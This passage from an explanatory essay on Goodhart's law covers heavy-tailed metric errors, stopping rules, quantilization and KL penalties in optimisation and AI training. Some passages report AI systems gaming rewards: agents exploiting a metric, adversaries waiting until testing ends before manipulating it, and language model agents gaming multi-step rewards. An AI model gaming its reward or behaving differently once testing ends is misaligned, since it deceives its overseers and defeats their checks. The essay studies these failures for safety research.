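If the error and the goal aren't independent, an ordinary score can contain a large error. An answer worth −1,000 that scores 5, for example, has an error of 1,005. Kwa and colleagues accept that a heavy-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error can add up to a light-tailed metric, but they consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice. That seems too confident for metrics with a fixed maximum, such as marks out of ten, which have light tails however bad the worst outcomes are.

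A heavy-tailed metric does not necessarily mean that pushing it further will waste effort or damage the goal. The heavy tail may come from the goal itself, in which case the metric can be an excellent guide to the very best candidates.

Even a light-tailed discrepancy does not rule out a strong effect. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Candidates more than 1 away from the average get exactly the score they deserve. Everyone else gets a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every value of the goal, and every tail is light. Working out the expected goal gives this curve:

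| Candidates kept | Expected goal |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Top 37% | 0.74 |
| Top 3% | 0.31 |
| One in 800 | 0.41 |
| One in 2.3 million | 0.57 |

More than half the gain disappears between the second row and the third, because most very high scores belong to ordinary candidates with lucky errors. The limit under extreme selection should be 1, not 0 as the paper states, because better candidates within the noisy group still need less luck than worse ones.

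Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of roughly this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw the goal fall even though reward models appear light-tailed. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for surveys of metrics' tails in real applications, to warn practitioners which tasks are risky. Such surveys would be useful, but Majka and El-Mhamdi's results on dependence imply that tails alone can't show which case one is in.

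### Measuring the goal in a few slices

A small number of direct measurements of the goal can settle questions that tail plots leave open. One ranks the candidates by the metric, divides the top of the ranking into slices, picks cases at random from each slice and measures the goal carefully in those. A random sample of all candidates gives the starting level. For the three kinds of error above, the true averages would be:

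| Slice of candidates, by metric | Average goal, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% to top 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Top 1% to top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Top 0.1% to top 0.01% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The averages rise in the benign case, stay level under a weak effect and fall under a strong one. If a slice averages less than the random sample, choosing from that slice does net harm. The correlation between metric and goal inside a slice is a poor substitute, because restriction of range shrinks it even when the metric works well. The careful measurement must also be free of the metric's own errors, which is why the school researchers used a separate audit test.

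The number of cases needed follows from a short calculation. Let σ be the goal's standard deviation within a slice, and measure n cases in each of two slices. The difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of that, the true drop δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So δ = 2.8 σ√(2/n), which gives

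n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

Detecting a drop of 0.1 when σ is 0.3 therefore takes about 141 cases per slice, and detecting a drop of 0.05 takes four times as many, about 564. The same constant appears in Zhou's calculation for tail indexes, where detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 scores beyond the cut-off. If the cut-off is the top 5%, this requires more than 31,000 prompts.

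Failing to find a drop does not show that there is a plateau. With 141 cases per slice, the 95% interval around the difference extends 0.07 in each direction, so two identical averages would still be compatible with a real fall of 0.07. To call an effect weak, one should first decide how small a change counts as no change, then collect enough cases for the whole interval to fit inside that range.

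The most extreme slices matter most and are the hardest to fill. Finding 141 cases in the top 0.1% takes 141,000 candidates, and finding them in the top millionth takes 141 million. A language model could write 141,000 answers, but no hospital will have that many applicants for one job. The calculation also assumes that the goal has no rare, enormous losses. If one case in 1,000 within a slice causes such a loss, a sample of 141 has an 87% chance of containing none.

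Slices also describe only selection from a fixed pool. For example, patients whose HDL rose most on torcetrapib had fewer heart events than other patients on the drug, even though the drug did harm. When pressure changes the candidates themselves, as in medicine and reinforcement learning, one has to measure the goal at several levels of pressure instead.

### Is a plateau or a fall final?

If the theorem from Khalaf and colleagues applies, a goal that has begun to fall under best-of-n will not recover, because it can have at most one turning point. But the theorem depends on an assumption that nobody can check without measuring the goal.

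In the log-normal simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, with a goal between 0 and 1, the expected goal seemed to rise, fall and rise again. They caution that some results looked noisy because the computer was handling extremely small numbers. A second calculation, using discrete, evenly spaced goal values, gave similar curves. With smaller errors, the goal never fell but paused before rising quickly again. Larger errors made the pattern more pronounced, though approximation errors again limited what they could see.

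The second rise is probably a rounding error. The program calculated the chance of a large error by subtracting a number very close to ½ from ½. A computer normally keeps about 16 digits, so once the true chance drops below roughly 10⁻¹⁶, the answer comes out as zero. This happens first for the worst candidates, who need the largest errors to pass the cut-off. Only the best candidates then seem able to pass, so the computed goal jumps towards its maximum. Evenly spaced goal values would not fix this if the program still did the same subtraction.

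The mathematics supports this. The hazard rate at a given error size is the chance, per unit of size, that an error which has reached that size goes no further. For log-normal errors, this rate rises to a peak and then keeps falling. Once it is falling over the whole range of errors that candidates need to pass the cut-off, a stricter cut-off can only lower the expected goal value. In the main simulation, the rate peaks at an error of about 2.4, so the expected goal value cannot recover once the cut-off exceeds about 3.5.

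The expected goal can recover after a fall. In the example with noisy scores for ordinary candidates, it peaks at 0.74, falls to 0.31, and then climbs towards 1 as selection gets stricter. But it passes 0.74 again only when selection is stricter than one in 10¹⁶, so for any real committee the loss would be permanent.

Plateaus are harder to judge. With normal errors, the expected goal eventually rises so slowly that in most samples it would be indistinguishable from a flat line. A plateau may also be the top of a curve that has not yet started to fall.

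### Warning signs

Some features of a situation make a strong effect more likely, and people can look for them before they have measured anything:

- Something the metric leaves out needs the same time, money or space as the things it counts. The danger is greatest if the omitted thing is in good condition today.
- Use of the metric changes the world it is supposed to measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that developers commonly test algorithms on fixed data, which cannot include the changes that an algorithm causes after release. In their simulation of a recommendation system, the discrepancy appeared to have a heavy tail, and they suggest that feedback may often produce one.
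- People or AI systems benefit from a high score and can raise it without serving the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that an attacker might plant data designed to make large errors more common. Social media algorithms that maximise engagement, for instance, can end up promoting false cures.
- Pressure leads to candidates unlike those on which anyone has checked the metric. Gao and colleagues thought this was the main reason that their goal fell.

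None of these signs depends on the metric being heavy-tailed, so all four can be present even if the metric passes every tail test. One also can't tell from them when the damage will start. In the employment office, the first and third signs are present from the start. A manager who noticed them would have good reason to count placements at ten and twelve interviews a day before asking for sixteen.

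## When should one stop pushing the metric?

It makes sense to keep pushing a metric as long as one expects the next gain toward the goal to be worth the extra effort. Suppose that going from eight interviews a day to ten gets three more people a month into work, and going from ten to twelve gets one more. Whether the manager should stop at ten or twelve depends on whether one more placement is worth the extra hours. If going from twelve to sixteen adds no placements, the extra hours are wasted. If it reduces placements, the manager should stop at twelve even if the interviewers have no other use for their time.

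### Putting a price on each candidate

Suppose a committee screens candidates one at a time and takes the first whose score reaches a cut-off m. If a fraction α of candidates reach it, the committee screens 1/α of them on average. With a price of c for each screening, it should choose the cut-off that gives the highest value of

E[G | M ≥ m] − c/α

In the earlier example, the goal was spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we deduct 0.0001 for each candidate screened, the deduction for 1,000 candidates is a tenth of the goal's range. The table shows the expected goal after this deduction.

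| Candidates screened, on average | Cost | Net value, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.913 | 0.899 | 0.920 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.943 | 0.890 | 0.837 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.865 | 0.800 | 0.617 |

The best stopping point is about 85 candidates when errors are normal, 10 when they are exponential and 13 when they follow a power law. If screening becomes ten times cheaper, the stopping point for normal errors rises to about 450, while the other two hardly change. Cheaper screening therefore justifies a longer search only when errors are normal.

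A committee that screens 1,000 candidates wastes about 0.1 on the extra screening when errors are exponential. When errors follow the power law, it wastes the same amount and the goal also falls by 0.21, from 0.924 to 0.717.

### Not knowing which case holds

The committee may think its errors are probably normal but give some probability p to the power law. If a step would gain g under normal errors and lose h under power-law errors, it is worth taking while

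(1 − p) g − p h > price of the step

Even if screening is free, the step stops being worthwhile once p reaches g/(g + h).

| Step | Gain if errors are normal | Loss if errors follow the power law | Probability of the power law at which the step stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 candidates | 0.039 | 0.074 | 35% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.130 | 8% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.105 | 6% |

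A committee that is 90% sure of normal errors should therefore not go from 100 candidates to 1,000, even if screening is free. With free screening, it should stop at about 190 candidates, whereas a committee certain of normal errors would have no reason to stop. At a price of 0.0001, a 10% chance of the power law lowers the best stopping point from 85 candidates to about 50, and a 25% chance lowers it to about 27.

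With a 10% chance of the power law, screening 85 candidates instead of 50 leaves the committee only about 0.001 worse off on average, because independent errors can do no worse than cancel earlier gains. A risk of net harm would affect the decision much more. If the step from 100 to 1,000 candidates risked a loss of 10, or ten times the goal's whole range, a probability of about one in 800 would be enough to rule it out.

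The committee could eventually tell from the scores which of these two kinds of error it had, but not whether the errors depend on the goal.

### A rule of thumb based on correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a simple limit that uses only the overall correlation ρ between metric and goal. They warn that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than

α = √(ρ⁻² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least 48% of candidates, and at 0.99, at least 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few real metrics could reach.

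The right-hand side is the noise-to-signal ratio ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. The limit comes from cases with thick-tailed errors, where the trouble can begin when α is about as small as ε. For normal errors, the same paper gives a far looser condition, that α should stay above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is about 2 in 100 billion when the correlation is 0.99.

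With normal errors, the expected goal keeps rising even beyond the looser condition, which marks only where the correlation among the selected candidates becomes small. Following the rule of thumb can therefore mean giving up a large gain. If the goal and the errors are both normal and the correlation is 0.9, keeping the top 48% gives an expected goal of 0.74 standard deviations above average, while keeping the top 0.1% gives 3.03. The rule makes sense only as a precaution against heavy tails.

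It is stricter than necessary even for that purpose, at least when the goal is uniform. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error, small compared with the goal's range of 1, and let z be the cut-off minus 1. A candidate with error ξ passes if their goal value falls short of the maximum by no more than ξ − z. If the cut-off is low enough for the best candidates to pass whatever their error, then:

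- The fraction who pass, α, is the average of ξ − z.
- Among candidates with the same error, the shortfalls of those who pass are spread evenly between 0 and ξ − z. The total shortfall is therefore half the average of (ξ − z)², which is (α² + σ²)/2.

Dividing the total shortfall by α gives

E[G | M ≥ m] ≈ 1 − ½ (α + σ²/α)

Stricter selection reduces the first term in the brackets by removing mediocre candidates, but increases the second by favouring lucky ones. The best balance is at α = σ. A uniform goal has a standard deviation of 1/√12, so σ is ε/√12. The limit should therefore be about 3.5 times smaller than the rule of thumb gives, because the paper makes a mistake about the variance of a uniform goal.

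The corrected limit works well in both earlier examples. With power-law errors, the original rule stops at the top 30%, where the expected goal is 0.841. The corrected rule stops at the top 8.7%, close to the actual peak at 7.7%. With exponential errors, the corrected limit is 10%, exactly where the plateau begins. For a correlation of 0.99, it is the top 4% instead of the top 14%.

It still doesn't apply to goals with no maximum. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, ε is 1/256, and the goal starts to fall only when selection reaches about one candidate in 4 million. Someone who followed the original rule would therefore stop about 16,000 times too soon.

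### Stopping when the metric slows down

The stopping method in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* depends on the angle between the directions in which the metric and the goal rise fastest. Designers must supply an upper limit θ on that angle.

The metric rises fastest when the system moves straight along the metric's own direction. At any other angle, its rate of increase is the maximum rate times the cosine of the angle. If the goal's direction may differ by up to θ, a movement more than 90° − θ away from the metric's direction might lower the goal. The cosine of 90° − θ is sin θ, so the rule is to stop as soon as

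metric gained per unit of movement < sin θ × the maximum rate

In the earlier wall example, the metric was y + x/2 and the goal was y − x/2, with an angle of 53° between them. When the system turns to follow the wall, the metric's rate of increase drops to 45% of its maximum. Any θ above 27° makes the system stop at the wall, where the goal is at its peak of 0.75. If the designers wrongly set θ at 20°, the system continues to the corner and the goal drops to 0. The paper also warns that a bound set too low may offer no protection.

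A bound set too high makes the system stop too early. Suppose the goal is actually y + x, only 18° from the metric, but the designers cautiously keep θ at 53°. The system stops at the wall, where the goal's value is 1.5, when it could have reached 3 in the corner.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Without the rule, falls occurred in only 19.3% of cases, so it usually stopped a system that would have done no damage. The losses were smaller when the angle θ was small. The method also requires tracking how often the system takes each action in each situation, which is imprecise and takes a lot of computation for large systems. Designers can estimate θ from expert judgements of the goal or from how the system learned its reward, but they need to err on the high side.

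### Stopping at a measured peak

Khalaf and colleagues offer a more direct method, called HedgeTune, for choosing n in best-of-n. It needs a one-time sample of answers with both a metric score and a goal score, perhaps from a judge that is too expensive to use every day. The method ranks the answers by the metric and solves for the n at which one more candidate neither helps nor hurts:

∫ g(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

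As before, g(u) is the average goal at rank u. The left side is the slope of the expected goal as n increases. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive near the top of the ranking and negative lower down, so the equation balances the goal among the top answers against the goal among the rest. In the earlier example, where g is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), the solution is n = √156, or about 12.5.

They also use the method with a softened form of best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λM). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, while a large one almost always picks the top scorer. In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the metric's ranking among the top 5%. From about n = 50, the softened version with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more of the goal than ordinary best-of-n. In the runs where any optimisation made the goal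 worse, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the metric.

A measured peak is only as reliable as the sample. With 1,000 scored answers, only about ten are in the top 1%, and these largely determine the result when n is in the hundreds. The equation gives the true optimum only if the goal has a single peak.

A sample taken before anyone has pushed the metric may also miss gaming. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on reasoning in AI systems that are part of the world they act on, points out that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing ends before manipulating a metric. It suggests that ordinary selection for noise tends to appear at low levels of optimisation, and adversarial failures at the highest. Good results at low levels of optimisation are therefore weak evidence about how the metric will perform at high levels.

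### Choosing at random from the top

People who can't measure the goal can limit in advance how hard they push the metric. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule she called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as ranking the actions in a trusted distribution by the metric, then choosing one at random from the top n%. The distribution might be the actions a human would be likely to take in the same position.

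If q is the fraction kept, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor either. Suppose one in a million of the trades people make would crash the stock market. A system that chooses at random from the most profitable 1% of those trades has at most a one in 10,000 chance of crashing the market. If crashing the market is the most profitable option, a system that maximises profit will choose it every time.

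Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a version of this guarantee in terms of the goal. Suppose the metric never understates the goal and overstates it by at most k on average across the trusted distribution. Then

expected goal ≥ (average metric in the top q) − k/q

This has the same form as the stopping rule with a price per candidate. The possible hidden loss, k, acts like a charge for every candidate screened. If the metric follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01, the guarantees are:

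| Fraction kept | Average metric | Guaranteed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| Top 3% | 2.27 | 1.93 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | −6.63 |

*When to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing gets the highest metric possible when no action may become more than a certain number of times likelier than in the trusted distribution. One must still choose q, though. In the uniform example with power-law errors, choosing at random from the top 1% still gives an expected goal of only 0.847.

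Carey's theory also shows when the guarantee fails. If the metric can understate the goal by any amount but overstate it only by a fixed amount, either full optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If the metric can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games. In each, an agent that fully optimised the metric did badly on the goal. For instance, an agent trained to lean forward fell over instead of hopping. Quantilizers beat full optimisation in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they kept the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball quantilizers had only 380 recorded games to learn from, so the top 10% was 38 games, which may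 have been too few.

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe. The paper also raises the problem of where to get a trusted distribution. Human behaviour is an obvious source, but it may contain few of the unusually good actions that people want from an optimiser.

Another weakness, which Taylor herself identified, is that the added risk compounds over repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires two particular steps, and people take each one time in 1,000. They would take both once in a million tries. A system that keeps the top 1% at each step can raise the chance of each to one in ten, and the chance of both to one in 100.

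### Settling for good enough

A committee that takes the first candidate above a cut-off is satisficing, which means accepting anything good enough. If the candidates are independent, this amounts to choosing at random from everyone above the cut-off, much like a quantilizer. The expected value of the goal then depends on the cut-off and not on how many more candidates are available.

Satisficing may not be safe for an AI system that can choose its own methods. MIRI notes that maximising is an effective way to satisfice, so a satisficing system might build a maximiser. A quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximiser is extremely unusual in its trusted distribution.

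Capping the metric has a similar effect to a cut-off. Suppose the committee treats every score above 1.07 as 1.07 and breaks ties at random. With power-law errors, the expected goal after a very long search is then about 0.924, its peak, instead of 0.5. The cap turns a strong effect into a weak one, because further search now wastes only effort. With normal errors, the same cap would prevent real gains.

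Kwa and colleagues make this point about a stock-trading system. Because financial returns are heavy-tailed, a system with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. A cap does little harm in other settings, such as Atari games, where researchers training AI systems commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. A cap also doesn't prevent damage that happens before the metric reaches it, such as when interviewers rush their cases to meet a fixed quota.

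### Why a KL penalty can fail

The KL penalty that developers of language models often subtract from the reward is another way to limit pressure. With it, training maximises

average metric − β × KL divergence

where β sets the size of the penalty. One would expect a large enough β to keep the system close to the original and so prevent large errors from doing much damage.

Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting a system's divergence from the original can fail when the metric has a heavy tail. However small the limit, some system within it achieves an arbitrarily high average metric by behaving almost exactly like the original but very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score.

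Suppose the original system's scores start at 1 and become eight times rarer each time they double. The table compares two ways of changing the system.

| Change | How often the original scored this high | Rise in average metric | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 1,000 in 1% of answers | 1 in a billion | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| Score above 1 million in 1 in 100,000 answers | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

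The second change raises the metric just as much, but its penalty is about 500 times smaller. Raising β therefore favours rarer and more extreme answers. In the second row, the system behaves as before in 99.999% of cases, so its average usefulness hardly changes unless the rare answers are extraordinarily good or bad. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise of 15 would require a divergence of more than 112 nats.

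When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, the penalty can let the goal improve exactly as if the metric had no error. The system that maximises the penalised metric multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(M/β), which equals e^(G/β) × e^(ξ/β). Because the error has the same distribution at every value of the goal, the second factor has the same average at every value of the goal and cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

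The cancellation works only if the average of e^(ξ/β) is finite. The average is always finite for normal errors. For the exponential errors in the uniform example, it is finite only when β is above 0.1, and as β approaches 0.1 the expected goal approaches 0.90, the same plateau as with selection. For power-law errors the average is infinite at every β, so there is no best system and the penalty sets no limit.

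The theorem shows that bad systems with a tiny divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the metric and the divergence, which might still improve the goal. They also use an informal model to argue that a fixed cap on the divergence would probably leave the goal near its starting level if errors were heavy-tailed. When errors depend on the goal, even light tails don't guarantee that the goal will improve. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

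The kind of penalty also matters. With the penalty that Sriraman and Block add to best-of-n, one no longer has to find the right n but still has to choose the penalty's strength.

### Reasons not to stop early

All these limits reduce performance when the metric is good. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly would hold back an agent's planning and execution generally, and would probably reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure.

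The paper is more favourable to limiting the kind of optimisation. In myopic training, a system never learns from outcomes beyond a short time horizon, so it has less incentive to develop elaborate plans for exploiting the metric. An overseer's approval can stand in for longer-term consequences. The paper cites experiments in which this approach prevented language model agents from gaming a reward over several steps, including in a programming task. The system can still optimise strongly within the short horizon.

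Improving the metric is often a better use of effort than stopping or continuing to push it. In the uniform example with normal errors, halving the size of the errors raises the expected goal from 0.953 to 0.973 when the committee screens 100 candidates. With the old metric, screening 10,000 candidates would give only 0.972. With exponential errors, halving them raises the plateau from 0.90 to 0.95, which extra searching could not do. With power-law errors, halving them raises the peak from 0.924 to about 0.96, although the goal will still fall if the committee searches too long.

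A stopping rule can also show when a better metric is needed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* suggests starting with a rough estimate of the goal and using the stopping condition to decide when to collect more information. In the wall example, the designers could pause training where the system first has to turn, and ask whether moving towards larger x is an improvement. If it is, that one answer lets them narrow θ and continue training, whereas stopping for good could lose half the achievable goal.

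| Situation | Cost of pushing too far | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Benign case | Effort that costs more than the remaining gains are worth | Continue until the next gain no longer covers its price |
| Weak effect | All effort after the plateau begins | Stop at the plateau and improve the metric |
| Strong effect, loss of gains | The effort and up to all of the earlier gains | Stop near the measured peak, or set a cut-off or cap |
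| Strong effect, net harm | The effort, the gains and possibly far more | Limit pressure in advance and measure the goal before each increase |
| Unknown | Depends on the largest plausible loss | Compare the possible gain and loss at each step, and pause to measure when the loss could be large |
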